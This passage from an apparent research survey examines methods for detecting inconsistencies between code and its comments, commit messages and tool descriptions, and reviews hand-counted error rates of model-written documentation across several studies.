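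Rong and colleagues also report that C4RLLaMA scored lower in the just-in-time setting, at 0.84, even though it had more information. When they changed only the format of the edits, from special tags to the ordinary format that programmers see, the score rose to 0.91. They suspect that CodeLlama's original training data included the ordinary format.

CCISolver uses a small detector to flag inconsistent comments and a large language model to rewrite them. The detector processes the comment and code with UniXcoder and the tagged edit with a separate network. Zhong and colleagues trained it in rounds. In each round, they sampled a tenth of the training examples the detector had got wrong, had GPT-4o write similar ones, and added these to the training data. Ten rounds raised the detector's F1 on CCIBench from 0.866 to 0.8954. C4RLLaMA, which they rebuilt on a newer model with 14 billion parameters,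 scored 0.887. The number of test examples the two classified correctly differs by about 16 out of 2,130.

*Larger Is Not Always Better* (Nguyen, Bui and Nguyen, 2025) presents CARL-CCI, a detector built on the 110-million-parameter encoder of CodeT5+. It reached an F1 of 0.934 on CCIBench, while the best of three fine-tuned models with about 7 billion parameters reached 0.885. Earlier detectors mixed deleted and added code in one sequence. CARL-CCI also receives the two as separate lists next to the comment, so it can more easily connect a word in the comment with code that was deleted. Removing the separate lists and tags lowered its F1 by 0.032, while removing its contrastive training lowered it by only 0.003. The three larger models date from 2023 and 2024, so the comparison isn't evidence about today's best models.

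| Detector | What it sees | F1 on JITDATA | F1 on CCIBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagging every pair | nothing | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Deep-JIT | finished code | 0.66–0.67 | |
| Deep-JIT with extra clues | the edit | 0.80–0.81 | 0.87–0.88 |
| DocChecker | finished code | 0.74 | |
| C4RLLaMA | finished code | 0.89 | |
| C4RLLaMA | the edit | 0.84–0.91 | 0.89 |
| CCISolver | the edit | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| CARL-CCI | the edit | 0.91 | 0.93 |

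The high scores on JITDATA are hard to reconcile with the audit. By the auditors' standard, only 54% of the pairs labelled inconsistent contain a contradiction. A perfect detector of contradictions would flag those and no others, so its recall on the dataset's labels would be 0.54. Even with a precision of 1, its F1 would be

2 × 1 × 0.54 / (1 + 0.54) ≈ 0.70.

C4RLLaMA scored 0.89, so it must have learned to recognise something besides contradictions. The labels record whether a programmer edited the comment, and misspelled or vague wording can help predict an edit. A classifier that predicts edits may help someone maintain a project, but the share of comments it flags doesn't measure how often comments are false.

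### The same detector on natural code

Xu and colleagues tested whether C4RLLaMA's performance carries over to existing comments in real projects. They gave the model 500 functions from five popular Java projects, each with its current documentation, and it flagged all 500 as inconsistent.

C4RLLaMA had been trained on single tags and summaries, so it might have handled whole blocks of documentation poorly. Xu and colleagues therefore split the documentation into 1,159 parts and ran the model again, and it flagged 1,158 of them.

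They measured precision by hand on a sample of 50 functions, which gave 153 pairs, counting both the whole documentation and its parts. An alarm counted as correct if the model had rewritten at least one incorrect passage, even if the new wording was also incorrect. The precision was 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.05 to 0.14.

Xu and colleagues checked two simple explanations for this result. A faulty installation of C4RLLaMA is unlikely, because they used its authors' scripts and came close to the published scores on JITDATA, with a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87. Their stricter way of counting wasn't the cause either, because C4RLLaMA's precision was still 0.83, with an interval of 0.67 to 0.92, when they applied it to a sample of 50 flagged summaries from JITDATA.

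That 0.83 is higher than the CCIBench audit would suggest. The auditors found real contradictions in only 89 of 200 summaries labelled inconsistent. C4RLLaMA flags most of that class, so by their standard no more than about 60% of the summaries it flags could be real contradictions. The two teams probably used different criteria to separate contradictions from missing details.

The fall from 0.83 to 0.08 is partly because inconsistencies are rarer in natural code than in JITDATA, where half the pairs are labelled inconsistent. Xu and colleagues confirmed inconsistencies in 53 of the 500 natural functions, a minimum because they checked only those that their own tool had flagged. On JITDATA, C4RLLaMA catches 87% of the inconsistent pairs and wrongly flags about 11% of the consistent ones. With the same error rates on the 500 functions, it would catch about 46 of the 53 and wrongly flag about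 48 others. It would then flag about 19% of the functions, with a precision of about 0.49.

The actual flag rate was 100%, so rarity can't be the whole explanation. A detector that flags everything doesn't show which comments are wrong, and its precision mostly reflects how common errors are. The flag rate is therefore more informative than the precision. It also doesn't depend on the judgement of Xu and colleagues, who were comparing C4RLLaMA with their own tool.

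Xu and colleagues attribute the failure to distribution shift, a systematic difference between the training data and the test data. In JITDATA, the comment and code of an inconsistent pair never appeared together in a project, because the programmer updated the comment and the code in the same commit. Natural inconsistencies are those the programmer missed or ignored. JITDATA contains such cases, but its rule labels them consistent.

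This explains why C4RLLaMA might miss natural inconsistencies, but not why it flagged nearly everything. The model may have relied on incidental features of the text, such as formatting, that differ between the two classes in JITDATA. Its sensitivity to the format of edits fits this explanation, as does the origin of the `@return` comments. About three quarters of the inconsistent ones, but none of the consistent ones, came from an earlier collection. The published results don't establish whether this is the cause, and they concern only one classifier.

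### Comments written together with the code

CCISolver and CARL-CCI, which have the best scores on CCIBench, detect stale comments by examining an edit, so they can't judge a comment that a model writes along with a new function. Post hoc detectors don't need an edit, but the strongest of them, C4RLLaMA, failed on natural code.

A stale comment was usually true of an earlier version of the code, so it often contains leftover names and types. Detectors can use these to flag the comment without analysing what the code does. For `@param` comments, Panthaplackel and colleagues tried a rule that checks only whether the comment begins with the name of one of the function's inputs. Its F1 was 0.88, close to the 0.92 of their best network on the same comments. They had included `@param` examples only where an input's name or type had changed, which favours such a rule. On summary comments, which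 follow no fixed format, the networks reached an F1 of only about 0.70.

When a model writes the function and comment together, it can draw on the same names for both, so a false comment need not contain any outdated words. Consider this Python function:

```
def by_age(users):
    """Return the users sorted by age, oldest first."""
    return sorted(users, key=lambda u: u.age)
```

The names in the comment match the code, but `sorted` puts the smallest value first, so the function returns the youngest user first. A detector must account for how `sorted` orders values to find the error. A model may also document a feature that it planned but never wrote. No earlier version had the feature, so there is no deleted code to reveal the mistake.

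Programmers' stale comments better represent a coding agent's errors when the agent edits an existing function without updating its comment, because people make the same mistake. Even then, a detector trained on JITDATA is limited by the dataset, which contains only Java code and mostly those inconsistencies that a programmer noticed and corrected.

The experiment by Kang and colleagues, in which trained classifiers failed to identify inaccurate model-written comments, points the same way.

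## Asking a language model whether the comment is right

A general-purpose language model can compare comments with code without special training. The simplest method is to give the model a function and its documentation and ask it to identify any inconsistencies. This works in any programming language and doesn't depend on the unreliable labels in JITDATA.

Xu and colleagues asked language models to check the comments on 1,991 functions from 20 popular projects in Python, TypeScript, C++ and Java. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, flagged between 90% and 97% of the functions, depending on the language and the prompt. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 flagged 82% to 91%, even though the researchers had instructed it not to report omissions. These rates are far too high to separate good comments from bad ones.

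### Omissions and invented faults

The plain prompt asks for "any inconsistencies or information mismatches", and documentation always leaves out some of what the code does. In a hand-labelled sample of 52 Python functions, 72% of the inconsistencies that Llama reported under this prompt were under-promises.

Xu and colleagues then wrote a prompt that defined over-promises, direct mismatches and under-promises, told the model to leave out under-promises, and required it to quote the conflicting passages. Under-promises fell to 28% of the reports, but the model still flagged 51 of the 52 functions. Only 10% of its reports were correct. In the remaining 62% or so, the model wrongly claimed that the code contradicted the comment or lacked a feature the comment described. Omissions therefore explain many of the false alarms, but a model told not to report them may report nonexistent faults instead.

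### How DocPrism sorts the answers

Xu and colleagues' tool, DocPrism, lets the model report omissions and then deletes them. The model fills in a form with eight fields, in this order:

1. It summarises the documentation, then the code.
2. It answers a yes-or-no question about whether the documentation describes something that the code lacks. If it finds an over-promise, it quotes the passage and explains the problem.
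3. It does the same for direct mismatches, where the question is whether the code correctly implements what the documentation mentions.
4. It does the same for under-promises, where the question is whether the documentation leaves out some of the code.

An ordinary program then deletes the answers about under-promises and shows the rest to the user. The model doesn't have to recall definitions or filter its own answers, because each question covers only one kind of inconsistency. If the model fills in the form incorrectly, which happened for 3.7% of functions, DocPrism reports nothing.

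To see which parts of this design matter, Xu and colleagues compared several prompts on the 52 functions, using Llama each time. The published percentages imply that only six of these functions were truly inconsistent, and they give the following counts:

| Prompt | Functions flagged | Real cases caught | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 49 | 6 of 6 | 0.22 |
| Definitions, with an instruction to skip under-promises | 51 | 6 of 6 | 0.21 |
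| Model labels each report by kind, and a program deletes under-promises | 25 | 5 of 6 | 0.32 |
| The same, with summaries first | 20 | 2 of 6 | 0.15 |
| DocPrism | 7 | 5 of 6 | 0.77 |

Xu and colleagues report that the flag rate fell from 98% to 14% and F1 rose from 0.22 to 0.77, although the two starting values come from different prompts. Deleting alarms after the model had labelled them as under-promises removed about half the total. Many others remained because the model had mislabelled under-promises as direct mismatches. The separate questions largely prevented this mislabelling.

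DocPrism caught five of the six real cases, but six is too few to measure recall well, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.44 to 0.97. (The paper gives the recall as 0.71, which is inconsistent with the F1 score it reports.) The fall in the flag rate is much better established because it was measured on 1,991 functions. The rate fell from an average of 93% under the plain prompt to 17%. GPT-4.1 with the same form flagged 17% to 24% of functions, depending on the language.

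### At least one function in ten

DocPrism flagged 337 of the 1,991 functions. Xu and colleagues checked each flagged function by hand and confirmed an inconsistency in 211, for a precision of 0.63. Precision was 0.70 for TypeScript, 0.66 for Python, 0.58 for Java and 0.56 for C++. C4RLLaMA's precision on the same Java functions was 0.08.

About half of the incorrect reports came from faulty reasoning about the code or documentation. Another 35% arose because the model couldn't see the other functions that the code called. In the Requests library, for example, a function documented as printing "bug information" prints whatever another function, `info()`, returns. The model couldn't tell what `info()` did, so it reported an inconsistency. The same limitation can hide real errors, such as the wrong description of `startsWithAny`, which relies on other functions to do the comparison.

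The 211 confirmed cases are 11% of the functions. Xu and colleagues call this a lower bound because they didn't examine the 1,654 functions that DocPrism left unflagged, which also means its recall on this dataset is unknown. At ten minutes per function, checking the rest would take about 275 hours. If DocPrism catches five in six inconsistencies, as it did in the small sample, the true rate is about 13%. If its recall is at the bottom of the confidence interval, the true rate is about 24%.

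The lower bound also depends on how strictly one reads the documentation, and a more lenient reader would count fewer errors. For example, one of the confirmed cases is pandas' `set_test_mode`, whose comment is roughly true of the file as a whole. One person labelled most of the functions, but two people independently labelled a sample of 200. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.74, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect.

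### Changing the question changes the answer

Kiecker and colleagues asked GPT-4.1 mini, a smaller OpenAI model, about `startsWithAny`. When they asked whether there was an inconsistency, it usually answered no. When they asked whether the code and documentation were consistent, it sometimes also answered no, and once gave the right reason, guessing that a function deeper in the code was case sensitive.

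They then tried both questions on their 71 inconsistent functions and the corrected versions, with and without the rest of the class as context. Each of the four prompts caught between 29% and 67% of the inconsistencies. Their precision was only 0.53 to 0.59, while random guessing would give 0.50. Together the prompts caught 81% of the inconsistencies, but only 10% were caught by all four.

Even when the model was right to flag a version, it often seemed to have missed the actual error. When asked about consistency without the extra context, it flagged 67% of the incorrect versions, but it accepted the developers' corrected version in only 26% of those cases. In the rest it flagged both versions, so its objection was probably to something else.

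Kiecker and colleagues suggest that asking about consistency leads the model to complain about style or missing error handling, while asking about inconsistency leads it to look for a specific wrong word. That fits the balanced set, where asking about consistency produced more alarms. But in their larger sample, where 90% of the pairs were consistent, asking about inconsistency produced more, so neither question is reliably stricter.

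Asking a model to explain its verdict can also change the verdict. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models over 700 programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program, and asked whether each program met the written requirement. One prompt asked only for a verdict, a second also asked for an explanation, and a third asked for both and a fix for any fault. The table shows the share of correct programs that two of the models rejected on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python tasks.

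| Model and tasks | Verdict only | With explanation | With explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | 26% | 59% | 73% |
| GPT-4o, MBPP | 36% | 74% | 88% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | 26% | 34% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, MBPP | 59% | 56% | 62% |

The prompts asked for the verdict first, so the written explanation could not have informed it. The request to explain and repair a fault seems by itself to have made GPT-4o more likely to report one. Across all five models, the most common reason for rejecting a correct program was an alleged logic error (48%), followed by a requirement that the task didn't contain (14%). Some rejections may have been reasonable, since short task descriptions can leave details open, but that wouldn't explain why the rejection rate depends so heavily on the prompt.

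### Commit messages

Programmers usually attach a short message to each commit describing what they changed, so commit messages are more like a coding agent's account of its edits than function comments are. *CodeFuse-CommitEval* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, a different team from the one behind RustC4) tested whether models can recognise false commit messages.

The researchers started with 50,000 commits and used Claude Sonnet 4 to write false versions of the messages. A false version could name the wrong function, file or component, give the wrong operation (such as "remove" instead of "add"), misstate the purpose, leave out a significant change or describe one that never happened. Claude then wrote a new message for each commit from the code changes alone. The researchers kept an original message only if it agreed with the new one, and a false message only if the new one agreed with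 the original and disagreed with the false one.

The filter left 32,160 true messages and 19,967 false ones. The researchers checked 700 of the false messages by hand and found that 694 were false. The filter probably makes the test easier, because it removes commits that Claude misunderstood and messages with information that the code doesn't show.

Six open models then judged each message, with these results:

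| Model | False messages caught | True messages accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | 85% | 83% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 80% | 89% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 73% | 89% |
| Qwen3 30B | 63% | 82% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 60% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 88% |

In Zhang and colleagues' results, the models caught 64% of the false messages and accepted 86% of the true ones on average, so they were better at recognising true messages. Zhang and colleagues conclude the opposite, but their paper seems to have swapped the labels of the two rates. The published accuracies are consistent with the rates only if the columns are labelled as they are here.

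Llama and GPT-4.1 had flagged nearly all function documentation, but the models therefore didn't flag nearly all the messages. This may be because the messages were short, averaging 85 characters, and because the prompt asked for a verdict with reasons rather than a list of every mismatch.

The models caught an average of 73% of wrong file names but only 47% of wrong purposes. In one commit to the database Apache Doris, a programmer removed a debugging line to fix a bug. The false message correctly described the removal but gave its purpose as better monitoring. gpt-oss-20B accepted the message under all four prompts the researchers tried. Its mistake is understandable, because the code change doesn't show why the programmer made it.

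The prompt mattered here too. When told to reason step by step, Llama 3.1 8B caught 70% of false messages, up from 22%, but accepted only 54% of true ones, down from 88%. With two worked examples added to the prompt, Kimi K2 caught fewer false messages (78%) and accepted more true ones (91%). Using these verdicts to estimate how often messages are false would therefore give a different answer with each prompt.

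### Descriptions of tools

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting language models to outside tools. An MCP server supplies a description of each tool, and the model chooses tools based on these descriptions, without seeing their code. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how often the descriptions are wrong. For example, one tool's description said it would ask for the user's approval before placing an order on a financial exchange, but its code placed the order immediately.

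They call a tool inconsistent when

Φ_claim ≠ Φ_act or Ψ_act ⊄ Ψ_claim.

Here Φ is what the tool does and Ψ is the set of its side effects, such as deleting a file or sending data elsewhere. The subscripts distinguish what the description claims from what the code does. The second condition holds if the tool has any side effect that its description leaves out. Unlike Xu and colleagues' definition, this one counts some omissions as inconsistencies. The difference makes sense because a model choosing a tool can learn only from the description that the tool sends private data to another company.

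Their detector, DCIChecker, first collects the tool's code and the project's own functions that it calls, up to three levels deep. This reduces the problem that DocPrism had with functions it couldn't see. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then judges the description under two opposed prompts, one that tells it to look for consistency and one that tells it to look for inconsistency. If the two verdicts differ, the same model receives both explanations and makes the final decision. Shi and colleagues compared the combined method with each prompt on its own, using 400 real tools that they had checked by hand:

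| Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Look for consistency | 0.96 | 0.47 |
| Look for inconsistency | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Both, with a final decision where they differ | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The prompts produced different answers for 153 of the 400 tools, either about whether the description was inconsistent or about the kind of inconsistency. With the same model and data, changing the direction of the prompt raised recall from 0.47 to 1.00. The final decision removed most of the false alarms while keeping nearly all the real cases.

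The recall of 0.97 overstates how well DCIChecker does on MCP tools in general. Shi and colleagues chose 200 tools that DCIChecker had flagged and 200 that it hadn't, although unflagged tools are about eight times as common. Five of the 200 unflagged tools, or 2.5%, were inconsistent. At that rate, DCIChecker would miss about 380 inconsistent tools in the full collection, compared with about 1,830 correctly flagged. Its recall would then be about 0.83, though this is a rough estimate because it rests on only five cases.

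DCIChecker flagged 1,907 of 19,200 tools, or 9.9%. But 2,170 of the 19,200 had no description, and the flag rate among the rest was 11.2%. The most common problem, found in 35% of the flagged tools, was a description that claimed the code did more than it actually did.

### A newer model with a narrower question

In *Do Skill Descriptions Tell the Truth?*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 on skills, which are packages of instructions and code that a model can load for a particular task. They looked only for security-related behaviour that went beyond a skill's description, such as reading a password and sending it to an outside service. They didn't count extra detail about something the description already covered.

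The detector in this study, SkillScope, gives GPT-5 each skill's description, a list of 11 categories of security-related behaviour and a map of the sensitive operations in the code. Two people independently reviewed all 4,556 skills without seeing SkillScope's answers, so the study could measure recall directly. They found inconsistencies in 428 skills (9.4%). SkillScope had a precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.965. The reviewers applied the same written criteria as SkillScope, which probably made agreement easier.

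He and colleagues also gave GPT-5 only the raw code and the description for 300 of the skills. It flagged 47 of them (16%), 31 correctly, and missed seven that it should have flagged. Llama and GPT-4.1 had far higher flag rates, of 82% and above. But GPT-5 was asked a narrower question, which may explain much of the difference, so the comparison doesn't show how it would do on ordinary comments.

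Stronger models have since replaced all the models in these studies. The very high flag rates come from Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1, and a current model might do much better with the same plain prompt. But Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is newer than both, still rejected more than half of the correct MBPP programs, so a detector built on a newer model needs its own test against human labels.

### When the judge also wrote the comment

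None of these experiments compares how a model judges its own comments with how it judges other people's. A model may repeat its original mistake when it checks its own comment. In the earlier `by_age` example, a model that wrote that the oldest users come first because it was wrong about how `sorted` orders values could misjudge the comment for the same reason. Running the function on two users of different ages would reveal the error.

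A model may also favour its own work. Jin and Chen cite earlier findings that models acting as judges prefer text resembling their own output. *Bias in the Loop* (2026), an audit of models that judge code, examines this bias among others and suggests that a similar style can cause favouritism when the judge and the author belong to the same model family. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reports that labelling work as the judge's own or as another's also biases the verdict, in both directions.

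Even with the author's name removed, a judge may favor comments written in a style like its own, or miss an error because it misunderstands the code in the same way as the author. Using a judge from another model family reduces both problems, though two models can still make the same mistake. The choice of judge matters most when comparing models. If one of the models being compared is also the judge, and it overlooks more errors in its own comments than in the other models' comments, it will appear more accurate than it is.

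## How accurate model-written comments are

Before 2024, researchers usually scored a model's comments by their similarity to a developer's comment or asked people to rate their accuracy on a scale. Neither method gives the share of comments that are false. Kang and colleagues found almost no earlier work that had measured this share, so they counted false comments by hand.

### The first count

Kang and colleagues removed the developers' comments from 180 public functions in Defects4J, a collection of real bugs in Java projects. StarCoder (an open model), GPT-3.5 (called GPT-3 in the paper) and GPT-4 then each wrote documentation for every function. One researcher compared each of the 540 comments with the developer's original comment, the function's code and the other functions it calls. A comment counted as inaccurate if any statement in it misdescribed what the code does or what the developer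 intended.

At least half of StarCoder's comments were inaccurate, compared with about a third of GPT-3.5's and a fifth of GPT-4's. With 180 comments per model, the 95% confidence interval for GPT-4's rate is about 14% to 26% from sampling error alone.

A second researcher independently labelled some of the comments, and the two researchers then discussed the results and agreed on final labels. The first researcher's labels matched the final ones in 87% of cases, well above the roughly two thirds that would have matched if every comment had been labelled accurate. But the first researcher took part in the discussion, so the 87% figure probably overstates how often two people would agree independently.

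The rates also depend on the choice of functions. Kang and colleagues picked the functions with the longest developer comments, and these functions probably need more explanation than most. A long comment has more chances to be wrong. If a comment makes six statements, each with an independent 4% chance of being false, it has about a 22% chance of containing an error.

People wrote all 180 functions, so these rates measure how well the models described someone else's code rather than their own. The models are also now several generations old.

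### Four kinds of error

Kang and colleagues sorted GPT-3.5's errors into four kinds:

- **Wrong intent.** The comment on the archive function that allowed any compression method, when the developer allowed only four, is of this kind.
- **Invented references.** A comment on `getOptions` said that it returns all the options added with a method called `addOption`. The relevant classes have no such method.
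- **Missing context.** One function returns an object of a type called Node. According to the comment, the object records where a piece of source code starts and ends, but the Node class has no fields for this. The model had seen only the function, not the class.
- **Misread code.** The comment contradicts code that the model had in its prompt.

The example of misread code comes from a function that calculates an integral related to the gamma distribution, a probability distribution whose shape depends on a number `a`. The relevant lines are:

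```
if ( (a <= 0.0) ) { ret = Double.NaN; }
...
return ret;
```

If `a` is zero or negative, the function returns NaN ("not a number"), a special value for undefined results. According to GPT-3.5's comment, the function throws a `MathException` in this case. A programmer who believed the comment might write code to catch the exception. That code would never run, and the NaN would pass into later calculations, making their results NaN too.

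The model correctly identified `a` as the shape parameter but still misdescribed a line in its input. Kang and colleagues conclude that giving models more of the surrounding code may not be enough. Today's coding agents can open the Node class themselves, which should reduce errors from missing context but wouldn't have helped here. The false comment also contains no outdated name for a trained classifier to detect. Calling the function with `a` set to −1 would expose the error.

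Missing context and misread code were the two more common kinds, and tests can often detect both.

### Nine methods that missed the errors

Kang and colleagues then checked whether existing methods could pick out the inaccurate comments. They tested whether each method's scores differed between accurate and inaccurate comments, using the 141 GPT-3.5 comments from the document-testing experiment. The p-value for each test is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the method's scores had no relation to accuracy. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

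| Method | What it does | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| DocChecker | Trained classifier | 0.735 |
| Deep-JIT, without the edit | Trained classifier | 0.207 |
| GPT-3.5 | Gives a verdict on its own comment | 0.249 |
| GPT-3.5 with chain of thought | The same, with written reasoning | 0.168 |
| BLEU | Counts word sequences shared with the developer's comment | 0.385 |
| SentenceBERT | Compares the meaning with the developer's comment | 0.177 |
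| CodeT5 | Compares numerical representations of comment and code | 0.669 |
| CodeBERT | The same, with a different network | 0.254 |
| CID | Looks for wrong answers to software questions | 0.747 |

None of the nine results is significant, but 141 comments are too few to rule out a weak relationship. If a third of the comments were inaccurate, a method would need a ROC-AUC of about 0.60 to reach significance, and a method whose true ROC-AUC was 0.60 would fall short about half the time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that none of the nine methods detects inaccurate comments well, but some might still be slightly better than guessing.

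The comparison also included errors about intent, which a method that uses only the code and comment is unlikely to find. That can't be the whole explanation, though, because the share of passing tests in document testing did differ significantly on the same comments (p = 0.002).

CodeBERT had a fairly high ROC-AUC on GPT-3.5's comments, but this was probably chance. When Kang and colleagues tried it on StarCoder's comments, its ROC-AUC was 0.35, which means it tended to score inaccurate comments above accurate ones.

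GPT-3.5's failure to find its own errors is weak evidence about newer models. The failure of BLEU and SentenceBERT applies more generally, because adding or removing "not" can reverse a comment's meaning while leaving nearly all its words the same. Similarity scores are still used, however. *CelloAI Benchmarks* (2026), a set of tests for models that document scientific code, scores comments by whether they cover the expected items and how closely they resemble an expert's.

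### One false claim in a long summary

Maharaj, Munigala and colleagues (2024), in *ETF*, prompted seven open models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, for detailed summaries of Java functions. Eight experienced Java programmers checked 411 summaries claim by claim, often spending half an hour or more on each one. The programmers found at least one error in 130 of the summaries, or 32%.

The programmers judged 9,933 descriptions of individual names in the summaries and marked 303 (3%) as incorrect. These errors clustered in 32% of the summaries, with an average of 2.3 per faulty summary. A published error rate is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers say what they counted.

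Maharaj and colleagues attributed 52% of the errors to complex code and 13% to misleading names. In one case, a function called `getJobID` only returned −1, but the summary described it as connecting to a database and looking up the job. In another, Llama 3 70B repeated a mention of name-value pairs from an outdated comment, although the code no longer worked that way.

Their detector, ETF, checks a summary in four steps:

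1. A parser, a program that analyses the structure of code, lists the names in the function.
2. A language model lists the code-related names in the summary.
3. Simple text matching links the two lists. ETF treats sentences about unmatched names as unsupported.
4. For each matched name, a language model compares the code with the sentences that mention the name.

ETF flags a summary if at least one description fails. With GPT-4o, ETF had an F1 of 0.73, compared with 0.28 when the researchers simply asked GPT-4o to find incorrect descriptions. Each score is the average of the F1 for faulty summaries and the F1 for accurate ones. A detector that flagged every summary would score 0.24, so GPT-4o must have flagged nearly all of them when given the plain prompt, much as Llama 3.1 and GPT-4.1 did with developers' documentation.

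ETF makes some mistakes because it relies on names. It can treat a correct explanation as unsupported for using names that aren't in the function. It can also miss a claim about a "prepared statement" because the code spells the name `PreparedStatement`.

### Commit messages and review comments

To describe a change, a model must compare two versions of the code, often without seeing the rest of the program. In *Hallucinations in Code Change to Natural Language Generation*, Liu, Lin and Thongtanunam (2025) fine-tuned three small models to write commit messages and code review comments, which are remarks about problems in a proposed change. They labelled 268 commit messages and 264 review comments from each model.

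The term "hallucination" here covers text that contradicts the code change, but also illogical text, text copied from the input, and text that doesn't serve its purpose. For instance, "This is a temporary fix" may describe the change accurately, but it isn't a review. The share of texts that contradict the change is the relevant figure for descriptive accuracy.

| Text and model | All hallucinations | Contradicts the change | Annotators unsure |
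|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages, CCT5 | 20% | 17% | 6% |
| Commit messages, Llama 3.1 8B | 22% | 20% | 16% |
| Commit messages, Qwen2.5 7B | 14% | 13% | 15% |
| Review comments, CCT5 | 47% | 27% | 22% |
| Review comments, Llama 3.1 8B | 46% | 24% | 41% |
| Review comments, Qwen2.5 7B | 43% | 25% | 43% |

One commit message falsely described the change as fixing a recovery feature "for protocol version 3", while the code added support for versions below 3. CCT5 generated a review comment objecting to the name `orderPathKey`, which didn't occur in the change. CCT5's review comments had both the highest BLEU score and the highest hallucination rate of the three models.

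The large "unsure" column makes these rates imprecise. Qwen's true rate of contradiction in commit messages could be anywhere from 13% to 28%, depending on how many of the "unsure" messages were wrong. The two annotators also found it hard to agree on labels. In the second of two practice rounds, Cohen's kappa was only 0.56 for review comments and 0.38 for commit messages. Agreement became almost perfect after they discussed their differences, but another pair might have settled them differently.

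Liu and colleagues also tested 26 automatic measures for detecting the hallucinations, including BLEU, a model's confidence in each word, and which parts of the input most influenced the text. The best single measure reached a ROC-AUC of 0.57 for review comments and 0.62 for commit messages. Combinations of measures reached 0.69 and 0.75, but the researchers fitted them to only 440 and 717 labelled texts, so they might do worse on new ones.

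*HalluJudge* (2026) reports better results with language models as judges. On model-written review comments at the software company Atlassian, its detector had an F1 of 0.85 at an average cost of less than one cent. The detector's verdicts matched developers' preferences in 67% of cases. A correct verdict may not match a developer's preference, since a developer may reject a true comment that isn't useful.

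### Newer models

Few hand-labelled counts exist for recent models, and most newer figures rely on other models as judges. *Remember Your Trace* (Bae, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared systems that document whole software projects. It tested them on 20 Python projects and used Claude Haiku 4.5 to judge what share of the documentation's claims the code supported.

| System | Share of claims supported |
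|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, prompted separately for each part of the project | 0.88 |
| Claude Code, overview file from its `/init` command | 0.85 |
| DeepWiki, a commercial service | 0.82 |
| MemDocAgent with GPT-5 mini | 0.98 |

Bae and colleagues' own system, MemDocAgent, documents each function after the functions it depends on and records everything it writes. It splits each new description into claims and checks them against its earlier descriptions of related code. If it finds a conflict, it looks up more of the code or rewrites the text.

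Checking descriptions against each other can reveal errors without looking at the code, because at least one of two contradictory descriptions must be wrong. In the systems that Bae and colleagues compared with their own, Claude Haiku found contradictions in an average of 13% of pairs of documents about related code.

The scores in the table are more useful for ranking systems than for estimating error rates. At GPT-5 mini's score of 0.88 per claim, 47% of comments with five independent claims would contain at least one unsupported claim. In the 2024 study, about a fifth of GPT-4's comments contained a false statement, and GPT-5 mini is unlikely to be much worse. The judge probably counted some true but unsupported claims as errors, and may have reported some faults that didn't exist, as other models did when they checked documentation.

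Researchers can also examine comments in real projects, but they then have to work out which ones a model wrote. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories*, used detectors of model-written text to estimate which code and comments were model-written in eight projects, including pandas, from 2021 to 2025. They measured how common this code and these comments were, what they contained and how grammatical they were, but not whether the comments were accurate.

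Even the estimates of authorship are doubtful. Developers' use of models rose sharply over the period, but the share of code that the detectors attributed to models fell, and the share of comments stayed about the same. The fall is more likely due to a weakness in the detectors than to a real decline. The comments they flagged also had a relatively low share of grammatically correct sentences, which is odd for text by language models. Ji and colleagues stress that they had no record of who wrote what and that their results are only indirect evidence. An inconsistency rate for the flagged comments would therefore mix models' errors with people's.

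### Describing a program and rebuilding it

Authorship is certain when the model writes the program during the experiment. Min, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Accuracy*, used this approach in IdentityChain, which tests whether a model can describe its own program well enough to write it again:

1. The model receives a description of a task and writes a program.
2. The same model receives only the program and describes it. The researchers replace the function's name with `func`, so that the name can't reveal its purpose.
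3. The model receives only its own description and writes a second program.
4. The researchers run both programs on the same tests and compare the outputs, including any error messages.

The outputs have to match but don't have to be correct, so a model can pass by writing a faulty program and accurately describing what that program does. The test therefore partly separates describing code from solving the task. Min and colleagues found that the match between outputs correlated with human judgements of the descriptions more strongly than BLEU and similar measures did.

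They repeated the cycle up to five times. These are results on HumanEvalPlus, a version of HumanEval with more tests:

| Model | Original tasks solved | Outputs match after one cycle | Outputs match through five cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75% | 84% | 76% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 81% | 81% | 68% |
| GPT-3.5 | 72% | 56% | 50% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 55% | 44% | 28% |

GPT-3.5 solved almost as many tasks as GPT-4 but was much worse at rebuilding its own programs. But on MBPP, the two were nearly equal after one cycle, at 86% and 89%. MBPP averages only three tests per task, compared with more than 16 in this version of HumanEvalPlus, so its tests may miss differences between the programs.

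GPT-4 could fail this test because its description was false, because the description left out a detail, or because it made a mistake in rebuilding the program from a correct description. Its 16% failure rate is therefore not the rate at which it misdescribed its code. GPT-4 failed a quarter of the original tasks, so rebuilding mistakes could explain many of the mismatches.

A match doesn't prove that the description is true either. In the earlier `by_age` example, a model that is wrong about `sorted` describes the function as returning the oldest users first. Given that description, it repeats the error and writes the same code, so the outputs match. A model that used `sorted` correctly would write code from that description that puts the oldest user first, and the mismatch would reveal the error.

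In *InverseCoder* (2024), models trained further on their own descriptions of existing code rebuilt their own programs more successfully than the original models did. They may have learned to describe code more accurately, or only to describe it in a way that they themselves interpret consistently.

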